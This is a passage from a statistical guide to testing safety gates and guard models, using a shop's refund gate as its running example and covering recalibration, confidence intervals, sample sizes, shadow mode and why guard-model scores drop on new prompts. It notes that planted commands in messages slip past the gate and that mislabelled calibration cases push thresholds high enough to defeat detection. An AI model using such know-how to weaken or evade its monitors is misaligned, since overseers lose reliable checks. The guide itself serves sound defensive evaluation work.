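Whenever anything that produces the score changes, the shop should check the gate before putting it back into use. Such changes include a new version of the underlying model, an edit to the prompt or policy text, and a change in how the software formats each request. The shop should also check the gate when its traffic changes, for example when it opens in another country, starts selling gift cards or redesigns its refund form.

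After a model update, the check that takes the least work is to run the stored calibration cases through the new version and count how many score above the old threshold. Shire and Kim tested this approach on 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer. Counting detected 94% of the damaged thresholds and cleared 89% of the undamaged ones. A rule based on a fall in AUC detected 2% of the damaged ones. A general statistical test for any change in the scores detected 97% but cleared only 54% of the undamaged thresholds, so it would often have raised false alarms.

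Stored cases can't reveal a change in customers, because the cases stay the same. To detect one, the shop needs recent proper refunds, which it can get from the random audit described earlier. A jump in the share of refunds that the gate blocks is a useful early warning, although it may come from more fraud rather than more false alarms.

Recalibrating means running the ranked-score rule or Learn then Test again on suitable cases. When Shire and Kim reset their thresholds on 1,000 stored harmless prompts, the average false-alarm rate in each of the nine base-model comparisons returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%, against a target of 1%. But the reset doesn't restore the old detection rate. In the Mistral update with the largest rise in false alarms, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. If too many bad cases now score below the threshold, the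 team has to retune the gate.

The calibration cases also need careful labels. With 1,000 cases and a 1% target, the threshold is close to the tenth-highest score, so ten high-scoring bad cases mislabelled as acceptable can push the threshold above the scores of all the truly acceptable cases. When Shire and Kim added that many harmful prompts on purpose, the reset probes caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The shop should restrict who can add to the set and have somebody review its highest-scoring cases without seeing the gate's decisions.

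New cases used to recalibrate a threshold can't also be used to test it. The ranked-score rule puts nine of the 200 calibration scores above the threshold, so the false-alarm rate on those refunds is 4.5% whether the gate is excellent or assigns scores at random. Learn then Test derives a valid confidence statement from its calibration cases, but those cases can't show whether next month's refunds will be similar. Xiao's threshold produced no alerts on the replies used to calibrate it, and the problem appeared only on the separate replies.

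If the shop has 600 newly labelled proper refunds from January, it could set the threshold on 400 chosen at random and measure the false-alarm rate on the other 200. That would test the threshold on January's traffic, so the shop would still need a sample of February's refunds to find out whether the threshold holds in February.

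## How many test cases are needed, and what should count as a pass?

In the earlier example, the shop had labels for 10,000 refunds, but only 100 were improper. The miss rate depends entirely on those 100. Labelling another 10,000 proper refunds would make the estimate of the false-alarm rate more precise but would not improve the estimate of the miss rate.

A confidence interval makes the difference visible. It is a range of true rates that fit the result, and a good 95% method produces ranges that contain the true rate in 95% of tests. The textbook method takes the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The Wilson interval works better with small numbers. *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark for language models, writes out the formula, here for k errors in n cases with p = k/n:

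[ p + z²/(2n) ± z√( (p(1 − p) + z²/(4n)) / n ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The refund gate missed 10 of 100 improper refunds, so the 95% interval (z = 1.96) for its miss rate is 5.5% to 17.4%. It raised false alarms on 198 of 9,900 proper refunds, so the 95% interval for its false alarm rate is 1.7% to 2.3%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked methods for calculating confidence intervals on simulated tests of language models. The textbook method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies it when there are many independent cases. With 100 questions, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Resampling the questions with the bootstrap also gave poor intervals. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely.

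The textbook method works poorly for gates because good gates rarely miss. If a test finds no misses, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the gate were certain never to miss.

### When the gate misses nothing

If a gate's true miss rate is p, the chance that it misses none of n independent bad cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still fits a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

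p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

When a test finds no misses, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the true miss rate. That limit is about 10% for a test of 30 improper refunds and about 1% for a test of 300.

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which another system, Sentinel Agents, caught all 162 attacks that its developers staged. By the rule of three, the miss rate on such attacks could still be as high as 1.9%, assuming the attacks were independent. As the paper points out, the demonstration included no harmless cases, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

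### From an interval to a pass mark

Suppose the shop will release the gate only with 95% confidence that its miss rate is under 5%. The test then needs a number of bad cases and a maximum number of misses, chosen so that a gate with a true miss rate of 5% would pass less than 5% of the time. Several combinations meet this requirement:

| Bad cases | Misses allowed | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 1% | Chance of passing with a true miss rate of 3% |
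|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 17% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 23% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 28% |
| 208 | 5 | 98% | 41% |
| 601 | 21 | almost 100% | 80% |

All five tests protect the shop equally well against a gate that misses 5%, but they differ in how often they pass an acceptable gate. A gate with a true miss rate of 3% has a 0.97⁵⁹, or 17%, chance of no misses in 59 cases, so it fails the smallest test about 83% of the time. The largest test passes the same gate 80% of the time because it has enough cases to distinguish 3% from 5%.

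A failed 59-case test is therefore weak evidence that a gate is bad. The team should first estimate how good its gate is, perhaps from the tuning set, allowing for that estimate being too optimistic. It should then use a power analysis to choose a test that such a gate would probably pass. If the gate probably misses 3% of bad cases and the team can collect only 100 of them, it should expect to fail, and it may do better to improve the gate or collect more cases first.

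The team also has to choose the row before testing starts. Suppose it plans for 59 cases, finds one miss, adds 34 more cases and claims a pass under the 93-case rule. Under this procedure, a gate with a true miss rate of 5% would pass at one stage or the other 7.5% of the time. Retesting revised gates on the same cases weakens the result further, as the section on reusing a held-out set describes.

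These pass marks come from exact binomial probabilities rather than the Wilson formula. Under a one-sided Wilson limit, a gate would pass if it missed none of 52 bad cases, but a gate with a true miss rate of 5% has a 6.9% chance of doing so. The Wilson interval is accurate on average over many true rates, but a pass mark has to hold at one particular rate.

### Ten runs of one scenario are not ten cases

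The figures above assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the shop writes 20 scenarios in which a customer seeks an improper refund and runs each one ten times, because the agent words its proposal differently each time. The resulting 200 runs are not independent, because if the gate blocks the first run of a scenario, it will probably block the other nine too.

The design effect measures the loss of information:

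design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same scenario. The runs count as separate cases if r is 0, while nine of every ten add nothing if r is 1. With r = 0.7, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3, so the 200 runs are worth about 27 independent cases. If the gate misses none of them, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 11% on its miss rate, compared with 1.5% if the shop wrongly treats the runs as 200 independent cases.

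*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many versions of each template. A small maths model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation across repeated samples of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten versions each of ten templates. In the second case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation between versions of the same template was 0.74, so the formula predicts that the standard deviation will increase by a factor of √7.66, or 2.8. The measured factor was larger, about 3.5, because the 100-template samples used much of the available pool and so varied unusually little.

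Adding more versions of the same templates hardly helps. When results from the same template have a correlation of 0.74, going from five versions of each template to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. But the correlation can be low. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding on tasks from 12 software projects, results from the same project had a typical correlation of about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

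A team therefore needs an estimate of r for its own gate, and a test with few scenarios can't provide a good one. If the gate misses nothing, every result is the same, so the test can't be used to estimate r. Qiu suggests using earlier evaluations, or a pilot with several cases from each of at least 15 sources.

The shop can avoid estimating r by counting scenarios instead of runs. It runs 59 different scenarios ten times each and counts a scenario as a failure if the gate misses any of the ten runs. With no failures, it has 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of scenarios of this kind would produce at least one miss in ten runs. The miss rate per run can't be higher than this share of scenarios.

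Repeated runs do help with a narrower question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. Running the 20 scenarios a thousand times would measure the gate's miss rate on those 20 almost exactly. For future customers, what matters is accuracy on the broader population, and that estimate needs a wider interval because the 20 scenarios are only a sample.

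*ClinGuard* is a proposed gate for AI agents that coordinate hospital care, for instance by sending referrals. The researchers took 200 proposed actions and made five faulty versions of each, one for each kind of fault, such as citing a policy that doesn't exist. The gate caught 91.1% of the 1,000 faulty proposals, with a Wilson interval of 89.2% to 92.7%. It caught four of the five kinds of fault at least 99% of the time, but the fifth only 56.5% of the time. Leaving out the fifth kind would have raised the overall rate to 99.8%, far outside the interval. Because the test covered only five kinds of fault, the interval doesn't show how often the gate would catch a sixth.

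### Comparing two versions of a gate

A team that has revised its gate should run both versions on the same cases. Suppose the old version missed 20 of 200 improper refunds and the new one misses 10:

| | New version blocks | New version allows |
|---|---|---|
| Old version blocks | 178 | 2 |
| Old version allows | 12 | 8 |

McNemar's test uses only the 14 refunds on which the versions differ, because the 186 on which they agree don't help to decide which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of those 14 would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction, would then be 1.3%, so this split is good evidence of an improvement.

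If the team had tested each version on a different set of 200 refunds, the same miss rates of 10% and 5% would give a p-value of about 6%. Using the same refunds removes the chance that one version simply got an easier set. For larger numbers, the usual approximation is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the two kinds of disagreement. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The example gives 7.1, but with only 14 disagreements the exact calculation is safer.

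The team should run a second McNemar's test on the proper refunds, in case the new version simply blocks more of everything.

A test may be too small to reveal a difference between two versions, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that they are equally good. An interval for the difference is more informative. For small paired tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the pairing, because the textbook and bootstrap intervals were wrong too often in their simulations.

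Comparing many versions also produces false winners. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### Setting both limits from costs

The 5% limit on misses has been arbitrary so far. Suppose an improper refund costs the shop $150 on average, and a false alarm costs $6 in staff time and lost goodwill. Each month the shop handles 100 improper refunds and 9,900 proper ones. If the owner will accept losing $750 a month to misses, the limit is five misses, or 5% of improper refunds. If the owner will accept losing $1,800 a month to false alarms, the limit is 300 false alarms, or about 3% of proper refunds.

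The shop can use the same costs to choose a threshold before the test. Each percentage point on the miss rate costs $150 a month, and each point on the false-alarm rate costs $594. Lowering the threshold is therefore worthwhile as long as each extra point of false alarms prevents at least four points of misses. If fraud fell to 10 improper refunds a month, each extra point of false alarms would have to prevent about 40 points of misses. The shop should therefore revisit the limits when the base rate changes.

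Averages are a poor basis for setting the maximum miss rate when a single miss could be disastrous. A company whose agent can delete customer databases might want a miss rate below 0.1%. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent bad cases with no misses. A company that can't collect that many needs another safeguard, such as backups that the agent can't reach.

The test needs a pass mark for each limit. With 2,000 proper refunds, the shop can allow up to 47 false alarms and still be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is under 3%. A gate with a true false-alarm rate of 2% would pass this part about 88% of the time. If that gate also has a true miss rate of 3%, and the shop uses the 601-case test, it has about a 70% chance of passing both parts. A gate that is over the limit on either rate has less than a 5% chance of passing both.

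If the pass criterion limits only misses, a gate that blocks everything would pass. In bench tests, *ClinGuard* approved none of 674 proposals, partly because the test records lacked forms that its rules required. It had high catch rates on altered proposals, but the tests gave no evidence that it would approve a complete and correct one.

The shop should write down both limits before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team whose gate misses 7% of improper refunds but raises hardly any false alarms will be tempted to decide that 8% was acceptable all along. That trade-off may be sensible, but the team would be choosing the standard to fit the result.

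### Combining bad cases from several sources

If 1% of refunds are improper, a shop would have to label about 60,000 randomly sampled refunds to find 601 improper ones, and few can wait that long. Shops can add confirmed fraud from old records, scripted scenarios and attacks written by employees, provided they record where each case came from.

Suppose a random audit suggests that 70% of the shop's improper refunds are repeat claims, 25% are late returns and 5% involve commands planted in a message. The team tests 200 of each:

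| Kind of improper refund | Share in live traffic | Misses in 200 test cases | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat claim | 70% | 4 | 2% |
| Late return | 25% | 20 | 10% |
| Planted command | 5% | 60 | 30% |

Pooling the 600 cases gives a miss rate of 14%. Weighting each rate by its share of live traffic gives 0.70 × 2% + 0.25 × 10% + 0.05 × 30%, or 5.4%. The weighted rate is the one to compare with the cost budget. Its standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, not counting uncertainty in the shares, which may be considerable if the audit found only a few dozen improper refunds.

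The binomial pass marks don't apply directly to a weighted rate, so the team needs an interval for the weighted figure or a separate limit for each kind of case. Separate limits also protect the shop if fraudsters change tactics. If planted commands rose to 25% of improper refunds and repeat claims fell to 50%, the same gate would miss 11% overall.

To calculate precision, the team should use the formula from the first section with the weighted miss rate, the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, and a base rate taken only from the random audit. Old fraud records need particular care because they contain mostly fraud that somebody caught.

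### Shadow mode

A team can also test a finished gate in shadow mode, where the gate records what it would have decided on live traffic while the business carries on as before. The shop then sees cases at their natural base rate and learns how refunds turn out even when the gate would have blocked them. The silent test of the sepsis alert worked the same way.

An appendix to *ClinGuard* sets out a procedure for choosing a threshold in shadow mode:

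1. Start with a cautious threshold, record every verdict and carry out none of the proposed actions.
2. Collect enough cases to estimate both kinds of error.
3. Have clinicians who did not write the policy judge a sample that contains extra cases near the threshold. Keep their disagreements, since these show where the policy is unclear.
4. Let the owner of the policy choose a threshold that balances the burden of alerts against misses, with stricter settings for irreversible actions, and record the reasons.
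5. Review the results before giving the gate any effect. If alerts later become too frequent, return it to shadow mode and have clinicians judge new cases.
6. Repeat the process when the policy or the underlying model changes.

Using reviewers who did not write the policy guards against the shared misreadings described in the section on labels. The extra cases near the threshold help the team set it, but the team must weight them to account for their chance of selection, as in the random audit, before calculating overall error rates.

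For step 2, the paper suggests a working minimum of a few hundred cases for each policy and hospital unit, but says this number has not been validated as a general sample size. It is too small for rare errors. At a base rate of 1%, 300 cases contain about three bad ones. Even at 5%, they contain about 15, and a gate that missed none of those could still have a true miss rate of 18%. The paper reports no results from live care, but proposes a trial at Duke University's hospitals in which each unit would begin in shadow mode.

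The procedure also uses fixed tests for each rule. Before a rule can block anything, it must catch every case in a required set, allow a set of legitimate cases, and abstain on cases the record doesn't settle. After every change, the team reruns these tests along with a store of past cases. Someone must review any newly blocked case, and a named person must approve any newly allowed one.

In shadow mode, the shop still pays every improper refund that the gate would have stopped. Shadow mode also can't show how people respond to a gate. Customers have no reason to reword a request that nothing has blocked, so the miss rate may rise once the gate takes effect.

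### What official texts ask of test data

The EU AI Act's *Article 10* sets requirements for training, validation and testing data sets. The Act defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation of the AI system" to confirm its expected performance before it goes on the market or into service, but the definition doesn't give a minimum number of cases. *Article 3* defines validation data as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning the settings that training doesn't learn. A calibration set would probably count as validation data because the team uses it to set the threshold, so a score on it would not be the independent evaluation described in the Act.

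The US FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is draft guidance on managing AI in medical devices and what makers should submit before marketing them. Its opening page labels the recommendations nonbinding and "Not for Implementation", so a developer can't treat it as a settled standard for test sets.

NIST announced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices, which NIST called preliminary, cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting results. NIST has also started a programme that keeps test data hidden from the models' developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The programme will begin with models that handle images as well as text.

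In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which builds on the NIST draft. The guide advises outside evaluators to consider whether a benchmark has enough items, which they can check with a power analysis, and to compare automatic scoring with human judgements on a representative sample. It also notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk that a model has trained on them. It does not cover adversarial testing of safeguards, so it gives no pass mark for a gate under attack.

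## What does a drop in a reported metric mean?

Suppose the shop's gate gets 96% of its decisions right on the refunds its engineers used for tuning, and 78% in a later test on refunds from another shop. The 18-point drop may mean the gate fails on new cases. But the score also depends on which cases the testers chose, how they labelled them, where they set the threshold and how the test software works. A change in any of these can lower the score even if the gate stays the same.

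| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Optimism in the first score | Score the unchanged gate on fresh cases from the original source |
| Chance | Calculate an interval for the difference, counting related cases together |
| A different mix of cases | Compare error rates within each kind of case |
| Harder cases by design | Have people judge both sets, and run other gates that played no part in choosing the cases |
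| A different labelling standard | Shuffle old and new cases together and relabel them blind under one written standard |
| A threshold that no longer fits | Reset it on some of the new cases and score the gate on the rest |
| A fault in the test set-up | Run the old cases through the new set-up and read the gate's raw answers |
| A real failure on new cases | Confirm the errors by hand, then write more cases of the same kind and see if they fail too |

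It makes sense to start with the set-up check because it takes the least work. If the old cases no longer produce the old score, the prompt template, the model version or the software that reads the gate's answers has changed. For example, a program that searches for the word "unsafe" will count "not unsafe" as a block.

Labelling standards differ even between well-known benchmarks. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model with a third label, "Controversial", for content that reasonable policies might classify either way. Strict mode counts this content as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. Strict mode fits the labels of the Aegis benchmark better because Aegis follows a stricter policy. The report's average scores use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, so a company that uses only one mode should expect a somewhat lower average, even on the same benchmarks.

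Several causes can act at once, so the checks often explain only part of a drop.

### Adding a third score

The shop can separate optimism from the other causes by freezing the gate and scoring it on fresh refunds from its own customers:

| Refunds | Accuracy | Drop from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning cases | 96% | – |
| Fresh cases from the same shop | 91% | 5 points of optimism |
| Fresh cases from another shop | 78% | 13 points of shift |

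The gate was right about 91% of the time on its own shop's refunds all along. The first 5 points of the drop came from the 96% being too high, not from the change to new customers.

With 500 cases in each set, the 91% is uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, so the optimism could be anywhere from 2.5 to 7.5 points. A 95% interval for the shift runs from about 9 to 17 points, so chance alone can't explain the shift if the cases are independent.

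"Shift" here includes every difference between the two shops' tests, including the labels and the software. The fresh cases from the first shop should come from the same period as the tuning cases, or the 5 points will include changes over time. Fomin's comparison of ordinary cross-validation with testing on left-out datasets corresponds to the last two rows of the table.

If a team has no spare cases from the original source, cross-validation or the bootstrap can supply the middle score. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation illustrated with a model predicting functional outcome* uses a bootstrap-corrected score as the benchmark for a model that predicts recovery after a type of brain haemorrhage. It compares this benchmark with scores on patients from other studies, leaving out one study at a time. Using several outside sources shows how much the result depends on which one a team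 picks.

### Separating the mix from the errors

The next step is to find out how much of the 13 points comes from a different mix of refunds. Suppose a gate misses 5% of easy cases and 40% of hard ones. If hard cases make up 10% of the test, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%. If they make up 50%, the overall rate is 22.5%, more than double, even though its miss rate on each kind of case is unchanged.

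In general, the error within each group can change too. Let p and q be a group's share of the old and new cases, and let e and e′ be the gate's error rates on that group in the old and new tests. Adding up over all groups gives

change in error = Σ (q − p)e + Σ q(e′ − e)

The first sum is the part due to the mix, and the second is the part due to changed error within the groups. Here is one way in which the shop's error rate could rise from 9% to 22%:

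| Order record | Share, own shop | Share, other shop | Error, own shop | Error, other shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90% | 70% | 6% | 10% |
| Incomplete | 10% | 30% | 36% | 50% |

The change in mix accounts for −0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 36, or 6 points. The change in error accounts for 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 14, or 7 points.

The split depends on the order of the calculation. The formula changes the mix first, while the old error rates still apply. If the shop changes the error rates first, the mix accounts for 8 points and changed error for 5. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes the same problem with medical scans, where the share of a drop attributed to a new scanner can depend on whether the analyst changes the scanner or the annotation protocol first. A common compromise is to average over the possible orders, which here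 gives 7 points for the mix and 6 for changed error.

The team has to define the groups without looking at the gate's errors. If "hard" means "the gate got it wrong", the error rate is always 100% on hard cases and 0% on easy ones, so the formula attributes every drop to a change in the mix of cases.

Broad groups can also hide the cause. Perhaps the other shop's incomplete records produce more errors because many of them are in French. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) proposes a method that searches for subgroups with a large performance loss. The analyst must decide beforehand the smallest subgroup and the smallest loss worth reporting, which limits the temptation to keep searching until something turns up.

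For a gate, the team should run the calculation separately on improper and proper refunds, since overall accuracy also changes with the base rate.

The AUC needs different treatment because it compares pairs of cases. Suppose a gate's scores are correct probabilities. In one test, half of the cases have a 10% risk of being improper and half have a 90% risk, and the AUC is 0.90. In another, the risks are 40% and 60%, and the AUC is only 0.60 because the cases are harder to tell apart, even though the probabilities are still correct.

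*Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* interprets a drop in AUC by calculating the AUC that a model would have on the new patients if its probabilities were correct. If the observed AUC is well below that value, the model fits the new patients poorly. If the two are close, a drop from the original AUC comes mainly from the different mix of patients. A team could use this method for a gate only if the gate's scores worked as probabilities.

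New cases can also raise a score, and a large rise needs explaining as much as a drop does. In *Predicting outcomes after blunt chest wall trauma*, a model's AUC rose from 0.80 on the patients used to develop it to 0.96 on patients from other hospitals, an increase the paper calls unusual.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

The cause of a drop can be hard to find, as an example from image recognition shows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

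"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" divides each drop in accuracy on a new test set into three parts: overfitting from years of reusing the old test set, differences between the old and new images, and chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could account for only about one percentage point. A single model's scores can't separate the other two parts, so the paper compares many models from a decade of research.

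Each extra point of accuracy on the old images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new images for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If reuse had caused the drop, newer models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because researchers had tuned them against the old images for longer. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, although they couldn't rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount.

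They also showed how strongly the choice of images affected the score. At least ten paid workers looked at each candidate image and marked whether it matched its label. The share who said yes is the image's selection frequency. From one pool of candidates, Recht and colleagues put together three ImageNet test sets:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
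|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same measurements. Accuracy was almost 12 points lower on the matched set than on the original, even though the matched set should have been about as easy by this measure.

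Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching was flawed. With only about ten workers per image, some doubtful images get a high selection frequency by chance. The original set's builders had already filtered it, so the new candidates contained more doubtful images, and more of the new images scored high by chance.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the matched one. Correcting for this difference and for the remaining noise reduced the drop from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 3.6 ± 1.5 points.

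The correction also weakened one argument against overfitting. Each extra point on the old set now corresponded to 1.01 ± 0.09 points on the new one, so newer models no longer had a clear extra advantage on the new set. The remaining 3.6 points could include some overfitting, ordinary differences between the images or further selection bias. For instance, the original images had met both the first workers' standards and the later workers', while the new images had met only the latter.

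The shop could make the same mistake when it replaces a retired held-out set. Suppose any reviewer would call every refund in the old set clear. Half of the new candidates are equally clear, and the other half are ambiguous, meaning each reviewer has a 70% chance of calling any one of them clear. If the shop keeps only the candidates that all three of its reviewers call clear, it keeps every clear refund and about 34% of the ambiguous ones. About a quarter of the new set is then ambiguous, although the recorded agreement is 100% in both sets. A second round of reviews by other people would reveal the difference, because agreement on the new set would fall to about 92%.

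### When some of the new cases are unfamiliar

The mix formula needs an old error rate for every group. If the other shop sells gift cards and the first shop never has, no such rate exists. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by comparing the two sources only on the kinds of case they share. In this example, the error rate again rises from 9% to 22%:

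| Refunds | Share, own shop | Share, other shop | Shared mix | Error, own shop | Error, other shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary returns | 80% | 40% | 67% | 6% | 9% |
| Gift orders | 20% | 40% | 33% | 21% | 24% |
| Gift cards | 0% | 20% | 0% | – | 44% |

The shared mix gives most weight to cases that are common in both sources. If p and q are a group's shares in the two sources, its weight is proportional to pq/(p + q), which is zero for gift cards. The method then moves from one shop to the other in three steps:

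1. Keep the first shop's error rates but switch to the shared mix. The error rises from 9% to 11%, so 2 points come from familiar cases that are harder and now more common.
2. Keep the shared mix but switch to the other shop's error rates. The error rises to 14%, so 3 points come from a changed error rate on similar cases.
3. Switch to the other shop's full mix. The error rises to 22%, so 8 points come from cases that were rare or absent at the first shop.

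Real cases seldom divide neatly into three groups, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability π that a case comes from the new source. If both sources have equal numbers of cases, each old case gets a weight proportional to π and each new case a weight proportional to 1 − π. Cases that the classifier can easily assign to one source therefore get little weight. The weighted average of each source's errors estimates its error rate on the shared mix.

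They tested the method on shifts they had created themselves, so they knew the right answer. A model trained on census data from West Virginia predicted whether people had a job, with 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. The researchers had left education out of the data, and people in Maryland tend to have more education. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to the second step, 0.8 to the first and 1.4 to the third. After the researchers added education to the West Virginia data and trained a new model, the new model's accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

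In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or younger and applied it to everyone. Nearly all of the 17-point drop occurred in the third step. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

Each step suggests a remedy. If the first is large, giving more weight to the relevant tuning cases may be enough. A large second step calls for collecting new labels or missing information, and a large third step calls for collecting examples of the unfamiliar cases. This match between steps and remedies is only approximate. In a third test, the only problem was that the training data contained too many young people. The third step was larger than the first, at 5.2 points against 2.0, but reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

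For a gate, the second step can be misleading. It would be large if the gate lacked some fact about the order, but also if the other shop's employees had labelled refunds under a 14-day limit instead of a 30-day one, so the relabelling check is still necessary. *ShapShift* (2026) argues more broadly that earlier methods of explaining shifts rely on strong assumptions or give only a coarse breakdown.

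The method also needs enough overlap between the sources. Fomin's classifier could usually identify which dataset a prompt came from, so comparisons based on a prompt's full text might leave few shared cases. Cai and colleagues let the analyst use selected features instead, such as the type of refund. The method works for averages over cases, including accuracy and the miss rate, but not directly for F1.

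### Ten guard models on public and novel prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts that Young wrote for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have learned from the public prompts during training, and recommends judging guards mainly by how well they generalise.

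The two groups of prompts differ in more than novelty. The public group contains 800 prompts that a guard should block and 500 ordinary conversations that it should allow. Young's description of the public group leaves out the conversations, but the overall accuracy of 85.3% only works out if they belong to it:

(0.910 × 1,300 + 0.338 × 145) / 1,445 = 85.3%

A guard should block 135 of the 145 new prompts, so only 7% of them are acceptable, compared with 38% of the public prompts. A guard that allowed everything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a gap of 31 points, without having learned anything from either set.

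Young doesn't report how many harmful prompts each guard caught in each group, but the published totals are enough to work out a narrow range:

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

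The mix of harmful and acceptable prompts explains nearly all of LlamaGuard's 26-point gap. LlamaGuard caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups, and its public score was higher because it correctly allowed almost all of the ordinary conversations. Qwen3Guard was about equally accurate on harmful and acceptable public prompts, so the mix explains almost none of its gap.

Qwen3Guard's gap is also too large to be explained by chance, since Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for scores on the new prompts. Granite's measured gap of 6.5 points is within that margin, so its true gap could be zero. The small gap is a weak reason to choose Granite, because the guard caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either group and correctly classified only 66% of acceptable ones. It did catch more of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, which is a better reason to prefer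 it for prompts of that kind.

The new prompts differed from the public ones in difficulty as well as novelty. Young wrote them to be less openly harmful, and acknowledges that he may have been biased towards styles he expected to succeed. A guard could therefore do worse on them even if it had never been exposed to the public prompts.

The labelling standard may have changed too. One of the new prompts asks for a refund after the 30-day limit because of a death in the family. Another asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Young's test counts both as prompts to block. A shop's refund gate should probably stop the first, but a guard built around a fixed list of harms has no return policy to apply. Many policies would allow the second because it is a safety question. Young reports high agreement between annotators (kappa of 0.89), but that doesn't show that the guards' developers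 would use the same standard.

Those two prompts belong to categories with 20 prompts between them. Even if Qwen3Guard missed all 20, it caught at most 49 of the other 115 (43%), so disputes over these categories can't explain most of the gap. But some of the other prompts ask for information that a student or security employee might also need. To find out how much the standard matters, someone would have to relabel the new prompts under Qwen3Guard's own policy.

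The choice of prompt template strongly affected some guards' scores. ShieldGemma-2B's overall accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across the seven templates Young used. Qwen3Guard's varied by only one point, or about 14 prompts. Even if all 14 were among the new prompts, its score on those prompts would change by 10 points, far less than the 57-point drop.

How the software read the answers could matter more. Young's description of it mentions the labels "Safe" and "Unsafe" but not Qwen3Guard's third label, "Controversial". If the software counted "Controversial" as safe or as unreadable, some recorded misses would be cases that the guard flags in strict mode. Unreadable answers seem to have counted as errors, because on one category of new prompts the guards' combined error rate was 96.8%, but they allowed only 87.3%. Whether an unreadable answer lets a prompt through in practice depends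 on the software around the guard.

### Does the gap prove contamination?

Contamination means that test cases, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. It could explain part of Qwen3Guard's gap, but Young accepts that the results don't prove it. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that outsiders can't rule out contamination in closed-weight models.

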